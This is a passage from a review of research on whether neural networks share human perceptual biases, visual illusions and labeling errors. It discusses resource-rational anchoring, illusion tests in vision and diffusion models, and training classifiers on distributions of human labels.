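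The time it takes to think also constrains judgment. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, propose explaining a mental process by asking which procedure makes the best use of a person's limited time and computing capacity. The best procedure under these limits can still give answers that break the rules of logic or probability.

Their approach offers an explanation of anchoring. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people said whether the number of African countries in the United Nations was above or below a number from a wheel of fortune, then estimated how many there were. Their estimates were biased toward the number on the wheel. Tversky and Kahneman concluded that people start from such an anchor and adjust too little.

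Lieder, Griffiths and Goodman (2012), in *Burn-in, bias, and the rationality of anchoring*, argue that it can be sensible to stop adjusting an estimate early. They model estimation as a chain of small random changes to an initial guess. The estimate is still close to that guess after a few changes and reflects everything the person knows only after many. As a simplified example, suppose a guess starts 16 units from the right answer and each adjustment halves the distance. If each remaining unit of error adds 1 point to a penalty and each adjustment adds 3, the total penalty is 16 with no adjustment, 11 with one, 10 with two and 11 with three. The best choice is to stop after two adjustments, with the guess still 4 units off. If each adjustment adds only 1.5 points, it is best to stop after three, with the guess 2 units off.

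The theory therefore predicts that people will adjust less when time is expensive and more when errors are. Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment*, tested this with a task in which participants predicted when a bus would leave. Everyone worked under four payment schemes, in which a second of thinking cost either nothing or 30 points and a unit of error cost either nothing or 10 points. After excluding people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers analyzed 24 participants. They estimated how much of the distance from the initial guess to the actual departure time each answer covered:

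| | Errors cost nothing | Errors cost points |
|---|---|---|
| Time costs nothing | 43.6% | 57.8% |
| Time costs points | 19.6% | 42.5% |

Both effects were in the predicted direction, and a second experiment, in which the researchers supplied the anchors, confirmed them. The percentages are harder to interpret because the buses were late by random amounts. Even a perfect forecaster's predictions would have varied less than the actual departure times, which looks the same as insufficient adjustment. The differences between the four payment schemes are better evidence, because the delays were random in all of them.

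### Can this kind of theory explain anything?

A theorist who is free to choose the prior, the noise and the cost of errors can make almost any bias look optimal. The psychologists Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis made this objection in 2012, likening many Bayesian explanations to just-so stories. The slow-speed prior is open to the objection because Weiss and colleagues had, as they acknowledged, no direct evidence for it, and they set the model's adjustable number by hand for each experiment. Stocker and Simoncelli later refined the model in *Constraining a Bayesian Model of Human Visual Speed Perception* (2005) so that it also accounts for how people's answers vary from trial to trial.

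Wei and Stocker reply that a theorist can measure a prior instead of choosing it, for instance by counting the orientations of edges in photographs. Efficient coding removes more of the freedom, because once the prior is fixed, so is the shape of the likelihood. In *Lawful relation between perceptual bias and discriminability* (2017), they derive a prediction that doesn't require knowing the prior at all. If D(θ) is the smallest difference that people can detect at θ, then

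b(θ) ∝ (D(θ)²)′

The average error should be proportional to the slope of the squared threshold, and researchers can measure the error and the threshold separately. Wei and Stocker found this pattern in published data on orientation, direction of motion, the fineness of stripes and several other quantities.

Speed is an awkward case because its errors have the predicted shape but the opposite sign. Wei and Stocker suggest that people may judge speed with a different penalty for errors, one that penalizes all wrong answers equally. That may be true, but they chose this assumption after seeing the data, which is what the critics object to.

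Experiments that change the supposed cause give stronger evidence. Lieder and colleagues set the penalties for time and error and predicted which way people's answers would move. Experiments with rotated and recolored photographs did something similar for networks. They changed which orientations and colors were common and checked whether the networks' sensitivity followed. Such experiments don't prove that human perception is optimal, but that matters less for deciding whether a network inherited an error than whether the error appears without human judgments in the training, as it does for orientation.

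### What a less noisy system would keep

Some human-like errors in networks therefore don't come from human data, and removing human judgments from the training would not remove them. But how large these errors should be depends on the system. If the height observer's noise had a standard deviation of 5 cm instead of 10, w would rise to 0.8 and the estimate for a person of 200 cm would average 194 cm instead of 185. Likewise, a system that can make each adjustment with less time or computation should make more of them and end up further from its anchor.

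This improvement has limits. A better processor can't recover detail that a dark or blurry photograph never recorded, so it should still rely on what is common when the input is poor. Uneven sensitivity can also arise without noise or a shortage of capacity. In the 2022 study, Benjamin and colleagues analyzed a simple network that learns to reproduce its input and could in principle do so perfectly. Standard training makes the network sensitive to the most variable components of the images first, and only endless training would remove the difference, so even a large network may keep some of the unevenness when its training stops.

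Training on human answers can take away the advantage of a network's lower noise. Suppose a network with 5 cm of noise learns to predict the answers of people with 10 cm of noise. For a person of 200 cm, the network's own best estimate averages 194 cm. People's answers for someone of 194 cm average 182 cm, so the network's output averages 182 cm. Of the 18 cm error, 6 cm comes from the network's own noise and 12 cm from the human answers. Across the population, the network's average squared error is 40 cm². It would have been 20 cm² if the network had been trained on true heights, and 25 cm² if it had reported its raw measurements without using a prior.

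## Visual illusions in deep vision networks

To find orientation errors in networks, researchers could train output units to give an angle. Most vision networks instead output an object name, a cleaned-up photograph or an estimate of motion, and none of these is a judgment of whether two gray patches look the same. Researchers therefore have to infer illusion-like responses from something else the network computes, and their choice of what to measure can determine what they find. A response is illusion-like if it departs from the physical stimulus in the same direction as human perception.

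### Testing a system that cannot report what it sees

One way to test a network for illusions is to compare its internal representations of images. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, a circle looks larger among small circles than among large ones. A network responds as people do if it represents the circle among small ones more like a slightly larger circle than like a circle of its true size.

Another method uses a decoder, a small network that reads out one property from a larger network whose weights stay fixed. In *MindSet*, a collection of image sets based on 30 findings from psychology, Biscione, Yin and colleagues (2024) attached decoders at five depths of ResNet-152, an ImageNet classifier. They trained each decoder to report the size of a red circle among randomly scattered white ones, an arrangement that causes no illusion in people, and then tested it on Ebbinghaus figures, in which small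 or large circles surround the red one. The decoders' errors did not differ significantly between small and large surrounding circles, so this test found no illusion.

The choice of training images matters because a decoder trained on Ebbinghaus figures labeled with their true sizes could learn to correct for the surrounding circles, while one trained on human answers could learn the illusion itself. Either result would provide little evidence about the larger network.

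Networks that produce images allow a more direct test, because researchers can measure the brightness and color of the output. With image generators, they can also measure prediction error. Many generators learn by removing noise from photographs, and their errors tend to grow when something in a picture is out of place. Researchers can therefore check whether the error is higher for the version of a picture that people find stranger.

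These methods can give different results for the same network. *Do deep neural networks perceive contextual visual illusions?* (Jang and Sinha, 2025) tested ImageNet networks on the Ebbinghaus illusion and three other size illusions. The response at the target's location grew with the target's physical size and did not depend on its surroundings. Decoding size from the whole pattern of activity, however, revealed human-like errors in the deeper layers. These results are preliminary, and they fit poorly with the null result from ResNet-152, where the decoders also had access to patterns of activity. A claim that a network does or does not have an illusion therefore needs to specify the measure and the layer.

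### The scintillating grid and its controls

The scintillating grid has white disks where gray bars cross on a black background, and people see dark smudges flicker inside the disks. In *ImageNet-trained deep neural networks exhibit illusion-like response to the Scintillating grid*, Sun and Dekel (2021) reasoned that if white disks look partly black, a grid with white disks should be more similar to one with black disks than to one with gray disks.

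They tested this in two ImageNet classifiers, VGG-19 and ResNet-101. Starting from white disks (luminance 1), they darkened the disks in 20 steps to black (luminance 0) and recorded the activity of the network's penultimate layer at each step. The distance from the original image is

r(μ) = Σₖ |aₖ(μ) − aₖ(1)|

where μ is the luminance of the disks and aₖ(μ) is the activity of unit k. Dividing r(μ) by its average over all luminance levels gives R(μ). If the network's activity simply followed the pixels, R would rise all the way from white to black. An illusion-like response would make it rise and then fall. The fall at luminance μ is

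d(μ) = max R(μ′) − R(μ)

where the maximum is over all luminance levels μ′ from white down to μ. Suppose, for example, that R is 0.8 for light gray disks, 1.4 for dark gray disks and 1.1 for black disks. Then d is 0.3 for black disks.

Averaged over 375 versions of the grid, R in VGG-19 peaked at a luminance of 0.45 and then fell. The fall alone isn't evidence of an illusion, because the peak is close to 0.5, the luminance of the bars. Disks of about that brightness blend into the bars and seem to disappear, which might make the image unusual for the network.

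Sun and Dekel drew a thin light border around each disk to keep its shape visible, and they repeated the test on images that cause little or no illusion in people. One set had wavy bars. Gray disks should blend into wavy bars about as easily as into straight ones, but people see a weaker illusion with wavy bars, and R also fell less. When they removed the bars, or shifted them so they no longer crossed at the disks, R did not fall on average. It also didn't fall when they pasted the disks onto photographs. Further tests with different backgrounds and borders also counted against blending as the main explanation.

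The networks match people only roughly. The two researchers rated the illusion themselves at each luminance level. Their ratings reached half their maximum at a luminance of 0.45, while d did so at 0.3 in VGG-19 and 0.2 in ResNet-101. Some images produced a clear fall in R but no illusion in people. The human illusion also depends on eye movements, which a network given a single still image does not make. The test can show that a network encodes white and black disks similarly, but it can't capture the flicker.

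### Brightness and color in networks that restore images

Some of the best evidence that illusions can arise without training on human judgments comes from networks that repair photographs. *Convolutional Neural Networks Deceived by Visual Illusions* (Gomez-Villa, Martín and colleagues, 2018) used networks trained to remove noise, sharpen blurred images or correct for the color of the lighting. Researchers can give these networks an illusion and compare two patches in the output that were identical in the input. If the patch that looks darker to people also comes out darker, the network has made the same error as people.

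The networks responded to illusions much as humans do, though how closely depended on the network's architecture and the size of the pattern. The researchers regard this as a by-product of learning to restore images. A follow-up, *Visual Illusions Also Deceive Convolutional Neural Networks* (Gomez-Villa and Martin, 2019), confirmed the effect for brightness and color in more complex scenes, but a closer analysis suggested that the networks' illusions may be very different in nature from human ones.

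*The Art of Deception* (2024) extends the work to diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. It reports human-like shifts in brightness and color in these models' internal encoding of images. The researchers then used the models to create new illusions inside realistic pictures, and experiments confirmed that these fooled people. This is a harder test than reproducing a textbook illusion because it requires predicting human errors that nobody had yet recorded.

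Ranka and Chopra (2026), in *Denoising Models Develop Human-Like Perceptual Illusion Representations Across Architectures*, looked for the layers where human-like responses to illusions arise. They used 35 color illusions, each with two physically identical regions that look different to people, and measured how much a network's activity differed between the regions. They calculated an effect size by dividing the average difference by its standard deviation across images. The effect size exceeded 0.5 in at least one layer of each of the six networks trained to remove noise. Three networks trained to classify images showed weaker effects.

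The training task seems to matter more than the architecture. A noise-removing transformer reached 0.71, while a classifier built from the same kind of components reached 0.29. However, one untrained copy of the noise-removing transformer, with random weights, reached 0.74, so architecture and chance can also produce a large effect. The comparison used only 35 images, which is too few to determine how much the training task, architecture and chance each contribute.

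Ranka and Chopra also tested whether the network uses this signal. In one noise-removing network, they switched off the 140 channels in a middle layer that responded most to the illusions. The illusion signal in a later layer fell by 44%, compared with 5% when they switched off 140 random channels. The 44% is probably too high, because they chose the channels using the same images. On images they hadn't used to choose the channels, the median drop was 22%.

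The signal did not reach the output. When the researchers inserted activity from an illusion into the processing of a matched picture without the illusion, the output pixels did not measurably change in any of the four networks tested. A test of outputs can therefore miss an illusion signal inside the network. This result does not contradict the earlier findings of shifted outputs, because those shifts may have another cause. Ranka and Chopra suggest that in diffusion models, noise may erase the surroundings of a patch faster than the patch itself.

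### Contours that are not there

In the Kanizsa triangle, three black disks with missing wedges make people see a triangle whose edges cross blank space. Early studies mostly failed to find this effect in neural networks. Baker and colleagues reported in 2018 that convolutional classifiers did not perceive these illusory contours. Ranka and Chopra recount that a 2021 study by Pang and colleagues did find them in a recurrent network, but only when later layers sent predictions back to earlier ones.

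Masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in hidden parts of photographs, gave more positive results. *From Local Cues to Global Percepts* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) examined individual components of such a network and found some whose activity separated the triangle from its background only when the wedges lined up. The evidence is pictures of activity in selected components, so it shows that the response exists but not how strong or common it is.

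In a later study, *Learning Perceptual Rules in a Fragmented Visual World*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) continued training two copies of one masked autoencoder, the first on 100,000 natural photographs and the second on scrambled versions of them. The scrambling kept texture and some coarse form but destroyed the arrangement of objects. They then hid the gaps in Kanizsa-type figures, had each copy fill them in, and compared the resulting edges with those the figures imply. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the copy trained on natural photographs scored 0.52 and the other 0.26. The second copy's edges were also less than a third as strong as the first's.

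The comparison, which used no human judgments, supports the view that illusory contours come from the structure of natural scenes. Both copies started from a network already trained on photographs, so the comparison measures a change to an existing tendency. The researchers trained only one copy of each kind, so they could not measure how much the results vary between training runs.

### Upside-down faces

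A photographed face looks grotesque when its eyes and mouth are turned upside down, but people barely notice this physical change when the whole picture is also upside down. This error is an illusion called the Thatcher effect.

Taiki Fukiage, in *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?*, tested 16 image generators and 9 video generators on 140 faces, each in both orientations. For every pair of original and altered pictures, Fukiage calculated

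u = L(altered) − L(original)

where L is the generator's average error in predicting the picture from noisy versions of it. The human counterpart was the drop in how natural people rated the picture on a five-point scale. Subtracting the original matters because a detailed picture is harder to predict than a plain one. Without the subtraction, prediction error had little relation to human ratings.

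To compare generators with people, Fukiage divided each difference by its standard deviation across all pairs. On this scale, the average response fell from 2.73 for upright faces to 1.09 for inverted ones in people, and from 2.24 to 0.84 in the median generator. Across the 280 pairs, the correlation between u and the drop in human ratings was 0.84 for the best generator and 0.75 for the median one. Much of this agreement comes from the large gap between upright and inverted faces. After Fukiage subtracted the average for each orientation, the best correlation was 0.53 and the median 0.41. These correlations are a better measure of whether the generators agree with people about particular faces.

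Fukiage also tested 288 pairs of computer-rendered scenes with altered shadows, reflections or lighting. The best correlation was 0.64 and the median was 0.33. Both people and generators were sensitive to a misplaced shadow when the object had a distinctive outline, such as a teapot, but much less so when it didn't. People found reflections of the wrong color very unnatural, but these raised the generators' errors only slightly.

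Human preferences do not seem necessary for the Thatcher effect. Generators trained only on ImageNet, without human preference ratings, reached a correlation of 0.58 on faces. But Fukiage cautions that most of the generators learned from large collections curated by people, so the comparison can't fully separate the statistics of natural images from human taste.

### Motion illusions

Illusions of motion have been harder to reproduce. The best-known test is Rotating Snakes, a still picture of rings that appear to turn, each made of a repeating pattern of dark and light patches. Watanabe and colleagues reported in 2018 that PredNet, a network trained to predict the next frame of a video, reproduced the illusion. In 2023 Kirubeswaran and Storrs found that the effect was inconsistent across separately trained copies of the network and did not reliably match human data, according to *Rotating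 Snakes Illusion Reveals Limitations of Visual-Motion Models in Explaining Human Vision* (Rosario, Cheng and colleagues, 2025).

In *Do vision models perceive illusory motion in static images like humans?*, the same team (Rosario, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) then tested ten networks that estimate the direction and speed of motion at each point of a video. They showed the networks the picture held still, appearing suddenly, and shifting by small and large amounts to imitate eye movements. They scored each estimate from 1, for a match with the rotation people see, to −1, for the exact opposite. As a control, they rearranged the patches so that people see no rotation. They also rotated this control picture to check that the networks could detect real rotation.

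Nearly all the networks detected the real rotation, but most scored close to zero on the illusion. Only Dual, a network modeled on the motion pathways of the primate brain, produced even partial rotation in the direction humans see, mainly when the picture shifted slightly. It responded in that direction to the gray and blue–yellow versions, but often in the opposite direction to the red–green version. In the 2025 study, which simulated eye movements differently, it had also responded in the opposite direction to the blue–yellow version.

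Rosario and colleagues tested what Dual's partial success depends on. Two other networks trained on the same videos did much worse, so the design matters. Removing either of Dual's two motion pathways or parts of its training data weakened the illusion, although every version still detected real motion. Dual learned from the true motion in its training videos rather than from human answers, so whatever is human-like in its response comes from those videos and its brain-inspired design.

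Other networks encode the physical motion instead of the motion people see. In the double-drift illusion, a striped patch moves along a path while its stripes drift at right angles to that path. Seen from the corner of the eye, the patch appears to move in a direction between the two. Maechler and Soni (2025), in *Video DNNs do not see motion illusions*, compared patches that share a physical path with patches that share a perceived path. The later layers of a network that had the illusion should group the patches by perceived path, but every layer of the tested video networks grouped them by physical path. The illusion works only in peripheral vision, where position is uncertain, but blurring the video to imitate peripheral vision did not change the result.

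Both failures make sense if these illusions depend on conditions that the networks lack. People combine uncertain estimates of position and motion while their eyes move, but a network trained to name actions from sharp frames has little need to do this. The blurring only approximated peripheral vision, so it doesn't rule out this explanation.

### Do more human-like networks have stronger illusions?

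If illusions came with human-likeness in general, networks that resemble people more should show them more strongly. Early evidence from VGG-19 and ResNet-101 seemed to fit this prediction. Sun and Dekel had chosen these networks partly because both ranked in the top ten of 148 on Brain-Score, which combines several comparisons of networks with brain activity and behavior. But testing the prediction also requires lower-ranked networks, to see whether their illusions are weaker.

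In *Comparing Brain-Score and ImageNet performance with responses to the scintillating grid illusion*, Kraus, Verkerk and Keemink (2025) tested 51 networks. Much like Sun and Dekel, they measured how far the distance fell after its peak, but they added up the fall over all the darker images. A network's illusion strength was its average fall on illusion images minus its average fall on control images. The subtraction is needed because some networks, such as EfficientNet-B6, responded similarly to the controls.

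In 41 of the 51 networks, the response was significantly stronger for the illusion than for the controls. But illusion strength correlated only weakly with Brain-Score (−0.15) and ImageNet accuracy (−0.06), and no network had both a strong illusion and a high Brain-Score. Architecture made more difference, since 7 of the 10 transformers without convolutional layers lacked a strong response.

The correlations are evidence against a simple link between overall human-likeness and illusions, but they are imprecise. For 51 independent networks, a correlation of −0.15 has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.41 to 0.13. The real uncertainty is larger because many of the networks belong to the same few families. Differences between families could also hide a relation within each family. For example, if transformers have weak illusions because of their design, mixing them with convolutional networks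 could hide a positive relation among the convolutional networks.

The scintillating grid may also not represent illusions in general. Ward's network showed only one of the four illusions she tested, so a network's response to one illusion doesn't predict its response to another. Kraus and colleagues also measured only the penultimate layer, although Sun and Dekel had found the largest response in ResNet-101 at a middle layer.

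Biscione and colleagues' objection to averaging tests of different hypotheses into one number also applies to Brain-Score. Two networks can have the same score although one matches early visual areas and the other matches human errors in naming objects. If illusions depended only on the first kind of match, averaging in the second would weaken the correlation. Kraus and colleagues take the weak correlation as a sign that Brain-Score may be incomplete, which is plausible, but it could equally mean that this illusion has little to do with most of what the score measures. Brain-Score also doesn't measure how closely a network's distances match human similarity judgments, so even a strong correlation would not have shown what alignment training does.

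### The experiment nobody has run

No published study appears to have measured illusions in the same network before and after alignment training. Muttenthaler and colleagues did not test the AligNet networks on illusions.

*Illusions in Humans and AI* (Yang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest experiment, in which Kubota and colleagues trained convolutional networks on people's judgments of brightness illusions in 2021. The networks came close to the human answers, and some showed stronger illusions than people do. So a network can copy an illusion when the training judgments contain it, but the experiment doesn't show whether judgments about animals and objects can have the same effect. *Leveraging Geometric Visual Illusions as Perceptual Inductive Biases for Vision Models* (2025) instead adds geometric illusions to the training of vision networks to try to improve their performance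 on ordinary tasks.

The missing experiment would train two copies of one network, one with AligNet's human-aligned teacher and the other with its control teacher, and test both for illusions. A third copy would be trained on human judgments of circle size that include the Ebbinghaus illusion, to check that the test can detect an inherited illusion. The scrambled-photograph study by Li and colleagues already has the right basic design, in which the networks share a starting point, receive matched training and are tested on the same images.

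For the Ebbinghaus illusion, researchers could train a new decoder on each copy, using scattered circles, and define illusion strength I as the decoded size of a circle among small neighbors minus that of the same circle among large ones. The effect of the human similarity judgments is then

ΔI = I(human teacher) − I(control teacher)

Suppose the decoded sizes differ by 2% in the original network, 3% in the copy with the control teacher and 6% in the copy with the human teacher, while people see a difference of 10%. Retraining alone added 1 percentage point, and the human judgments added another 3, which is 30% of the human illusion. The decoders should be about equally accurate, because an inaccurate decoder gives estimates that are too close to the average size, which makes any illusion look smaller.

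AligNet's data contain no judgments of size, so networks are more likely to acquire size illusions from judgments of how similar two pictures look, such as those used to train DreamSim. Alignment training could also weaken illusions, many of which depend on the overall arrangement of an image. Li and colleagues found that fine-tuning for classification made networks much less sensitive to that arrangement.

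The experiment should cover several illusions, because they don't reliably occur together. It should measure each one at several layers and in the network's output, using control images specific to that illusion. It should also include several separately trained copies for each teacher, because PredNet's illusion varied from one copy to the next. With only one copy per teacher, a difference of 3 percentage points could be chance.

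## Classifiers trained on the full spread of human labels

Most image classifiers learn from one label per image, even when people disagree about what the image shows. If 70 of 100 people call a blurry animal a cat and 30 call it a dog, the usual training label is just "cat". Some researchers instead train on the label distribution, the proportion of people who chose each category. This tends to make a classifier's confidence more sensible, but the proportions also include people's mistakes.

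### Training on proportions

A classifier gives each category a score and converts the scores into probabilities. Training usually minimizes the cross-entropy

L = −Σ p_c log q_c

where the sum runs over the categories, p_c is the target for category c and q_c is the classifier's probability for it. With a single label, the target is 1 for that category and 0 for the others. With a label distribution, the target is the share of people who chose each category. As with AligNet's soft labels, matching the human proportions then gives the lowest loss.

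The slope of the loss with respect to a category's score is q_c − p_c. Training raises the score when the slope is negative and lowers it when the slope is positive. For the blurry animal, with cat and dog as the only categories:

| Classifier's probability for cat | Loss, single label | Slope for cat, single label | Loss, 70/30 target | Slope for cat, 70/30 target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | −0.50 | 0.69 | −0.20 |
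| 70% | 0.36 | −0.30 | 0.61 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.11 | −0.10 | 0.76 | +0.20 |
| 99% | 0.01 | −0.01 | 1.39 | +0.29 |

At 90%, the single label still pushes the classifier toward certainty, while the human proportions push it back toward 70%.

In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) justify training on the full spread of human labels by considering the labels a classifier will encounter in the future. A single label is the best target only if nobody would ever give the image a different one. Otherwise the target should be the probability of each category given the image, which they propose estimating from the proportion of people who choose each category. Whether a network inherits human errors depends on how good that estimate is.

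### CIFAR-10H

Peterson and colleagues collected labels for the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of photographs in ten categories such as cat, truck and ship. The images are only 32 by 32 pixels, so people disagree about some of them. Each of 2,571 participants labeled 200 images. The researchers excluded 14 participants who failed attention checks, which left 511,400 judgments, about 51 per image. About 30% of the images accounted for most of the disagreement.

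The researchers trained eight network architectures on these images, once with the original labels and once with the proportions of human labels. They then tested both versions on other images, some quite unlike the training set. Every architecture did better on every test set when trained with the human proportions. Average accuracy rose from 83.5% to 84.5% on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and from 49.4% to 51.4% on the most distant test set, where gazelles counted as deer and zebras as horses.

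The networks' probabilities improved more than their accuracy. Cross-entropy against the correct labels fell by 38% on the most distant set. Networks trained on the proportions of human labels were much less confident when wrong and only slightly less confident when right. Their second guesses also matched people's second choices about 5% better.

Training on human labels also gave limited protection against adversarial attacks, which change pixels slightly to cause errors. Under a simple one-step attack, average accuracy was about 25% with human labels and 21% without, and five of the eight architectures did better with them. A stronger attack, which adjusts the pixels repeatedly, reduced accuracy to 1% with human labels and 0% without.

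### How much of the benefit comes from people?

Any target that spreads probability over several categories discourages overconfidence. Peterson and colleagues therefore compared human proportions with other soft labels. They first trained each network on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, then fine-tuned copies with different labels. One alternative, mixup, blends pairs of images and their labels. Another averages the human proportions within each category, so every cat photograph gets the same target. A third draws a new single label from the human proportions each time an image appears.

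The cross-entropies for one architecture, VGG, were as follows (lower is better):

| Labels used in fine-tuning | Against human proportions, held-out images | Against correct labels, held-out images | Against correct labels, newly collected images |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.76 |
| Correct labels | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.59 |
| Mixup | 0.47 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Human proportions, averaged by category | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.49 |
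| Human proportions for each image | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.48 |
| Single labels drawn from human proportions | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.47 |

Training on the label proportions for each image clearly brought the network closest to people. On newly collected images, however, training on category averages worked almost as well, and for two other architectures it worked slightly better. Much of the benefit on new images may therefore come from learning which categories people tend to confuse, rather than which images they find hard.

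The networks could be more accurate and still repeat human errors, because CIFAR-10's original labels also come from people. A mistake shared by the original labelers and the new participants would count as correct in both training and testing.

### Ambiguity, guessing and confusion

The same 70/30 split can arise in very different ways:

| Photograph | Why 30% of people answer "dog" | Correct target |
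|---|---|---|
| A blurry animal of a kind that is a cat 70% of the time | The image does not settle the answer | 70% cat, 30% dog |
| A sharp picture of an ordinary cat | 60% of people are not paying attention and guess, half of them wrongly | 100% cat |
| A sharp picture of a hairless cat | 30% of people mistake hairless cats for dogs | 100% cat |

The cross-entropy uses only the label proportions, so the loss and its slopes are the same in all three cases. A classifier that fits the data perfectly assigns a 70% probability to "cat" for each photograph.

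Labelers' inattention has little to do with what a picture shows, so it mostly lowers the classifier's confidence across all new images. But their confusion about hairless cats is tied to a visible feature, so the classifier can learn that confusion and apply it to hairless cats that nobody labeled.

Even for the blurry animal, the share of people who choose each label may be a poor estimate of its probability. If everyone notices that the animal is more likely a cat and answers accordingly, 100% say "cat" even though 30% of such animals are dogs, which can make the image look clearer than it is.

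The problem is worse when most people are wrong. A slow worm looks like a snake but is a legless lizard, and a close photograph can show the difference because slow worms have eyelids and snakes don't. Suppose 80% of labelers answer "snake" and 20% "lizard". A classifier that reproduces these proportions has a loss of 0.50, while one that correctly gives "lizard" a probability of 95% has a higher loss of 2.41.

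Training on the whole distribution still does less damage than training on the majority vote, which would teach the classifier to be certain of "snake". The distribution keeps the correct answer as a second guess, with a probability of 20%.

### When the spread helps and when it misleads

Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, argue that when labelers legitimately disagree, the distribution of their labels is the correct training target, not a noisy estimate of one. They compared training on this distribution with training on majority labels, using three datasets: difficult CIFAR-10H images, politeness ratings, and ChaosNLI, in which 100 people judge whether one sentence follows from another. Training on the distribution improved accuracy only on ChaosNLI, from 51.8% to 55.3%, but reduced the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the human distribution on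 all three. The paper reports an average reduction of 32%, but its results show 32% for the images, 13% for ChaosNLI and 16% for politeness, which average about 20%.

Their position is persuasive for politeness, which depends largely on how people take a remark, but weaker for photographs of animals, where an answer can be wrong no matter how many people give it. The argument covers only legitimate disagreement, but training uses all disagreement, so a network can also lower the divergence by copying people's confusion.

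Digits offer a clearer test, because the person who wrote a digit knows which one it was meant to be. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, asked 480 people to answer "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each possible digit. This let each person express doubt, so the spread of labels did not depend only on differences between people. Each image received about six annotations.

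New annotations can also change which label is most common, so a gain from soft labels may actually come from corrected labels. To separate the two effects, the researchers trained one set of networks on the new majority labels and another on the full distributions. For handwritten digits that people disagreed about, the new majority labels changed accuracy by −0.4 to +1.7 percentage points, and using the full distribution added 0.9 to 4.9 points.

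Those figures use the new annotators' majority as the correct answer. Networks trained on the distributions still did 1.2 to 2.3 points better than networks trained on the original labels when the correct answer was the digit the writer intended. The gains are small relative to the variation between training runs, but they suggest that human disagreement carries information about the images. Training on the new majority labels alone made two of the three networks worse at identifying the intended digit. If someone writes a 7 that most people read as a 1, a network trained on the majority label learns to classify it as a 1.

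Soft labels from a machine can mislead too. Pavlovic and colleagues also had people annotate artificial digits whose label distributions came from a neural network. For about a third of the digits, the most common human answer differed from the network's top label. On the digits that people disagreed about, networks trained on the machine labels scored 77–88% against those labels but only 54–56% against human answers. Networks trained on human labels did worse than these networks against the machine labels but better against human answers. A network can thus look good because its training and test labels come from the same source, even when that source is a group of people who share a confusion.

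The choice of labels also affects how researchers correct a network's confidence after training. Temperature scaling, a common method, divides all of a network's scores by one number, chosen to fit single labels. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (Dogah, 2026) found that this left networks too confident compared with the spread of human answers. The shortfall, measured by an error score called the Brier score, was 0.002 to 0.003 on CIFAR-10H and 0.045 to 0.134 on ChaosNLI, where people disagree more.

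But matching human disagreement is the right goal only if the disagreement reflects ambiguity. Suppose a network classifies 95% of a set of clear photographs correctly, while only 70% of people label each one correctly. To match its accuracy, the network's confidence should be 95%, but fitting it to human labels would lower that confidence to 70%.

### Do the network's errors fall where people's do?

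A network that has inherited human confusions should fail on the same images as people, more often than its accuracy alone would predict. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, measure this with error consistency. If a person and a network have accuracies a and b, and their errors are unrelated, they are both right or both wrong on a share of images equal to

e = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

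If the observed share is o, error consistency is

κ = (o − e) / (1 − e)

Error consistency (κ) is 0 when two observers' errors overlap no more than chance predicts and 1 when the two fail on exactly the same images. Correcting for chance matters because, as *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) points out, two unrelated observers with 95% accuracy will both be right or both be wrong on 90.5% of images. If both are 80% accurate, the match expected by chance is 0.68, and an observed match of 0.84 gives κ = (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.5.

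Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, prove that when two observers are equally accurate, their error consistency (κ) equals the share of responses one would have to copy from the other if it answered independently the rest of the time. The copying is hypothetical and only helps interpret κ. Geirhos and colleagues treat consistent errors as necessary but not sufficient for a shared strategy, because two systems can fail on the same images for different reasons.

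Unequal accuracy limits how high κ can be. Suppose a person is right on 80% of images and a network on 95%, and the person also gets wrong every image the network does. κ is still only 0.35. Training on human labels often changes accuracy, so κ could rise or fall without any change in how humanlike the errors are. The measure is also noisy. Klein and colleagues recommend using at least 1,000 images, and find that many published differences between networks are too small to distinguish from chance.

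Error consistency also doesn't depend on which wrong answer each observer gives. If a person labels a cat as a dog and a network labels it as a truck, they count as agreeing because both are wrong. Misclassification agreement takes the labels into account by applying the same formula to those the two observers choose on images both get wrong. If they give the same wrong label on 60% of those images, and chance would produce 20%, the agreement is (0.6 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2) = 0.5.

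To test for inheritance with these measures, researchers would fine-tune one copy of a network on the proportions of people who chose each label and another on the correct labels for the same images. They would then check whether the first copy shares more of new participants' wrong answers. The copies should have similar accuracy, and the correct answers for the test images should be known independently. To exclude ambiguous images, researchers should use only those that some careful viewers reliably get right from the same pixels. Peterson and colleagues had suitable pairs of networks, but they measured the fit to the whole distribution of human labels, which mixes confusion with ambiguity.

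### Human and machine errors at matched difficulty

Existing comparisons measure how closely the errors of networks without this training match people's. Geirhos and colleagues found that standard ImageNet classifiers shared many errors with one another but few with people beyond what chance would produce. On a newer set of distorted images, *LAION-C* (2025) reports κ, a measure of agreement beyond chance, between 0.15 and 0.45. More accurate networks do not necessarily make more humanlike errors. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, SigLIP was more accurate than people, but its answers correlated at 0.53 with how many people got each item right, compared with 0.81 for the language model Claude Opus 4.6.

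Such comparisons depend on how hard the images are. A blur and a loss of contrast have no common unit, so a network may appear less human merely because one distortion was stronger. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, address this by measuring distortion through its effect on people. Their score is

Δ = (l_d − l_u) / s_u

where l is people's average accuracy on the logit scale, ln(a / (1 − a)), for distorted (d) and undistorted (u) images, and s_u is the standard deviation for undistorted images. A strongly negative score means that the distortion made recognition much harder for people.

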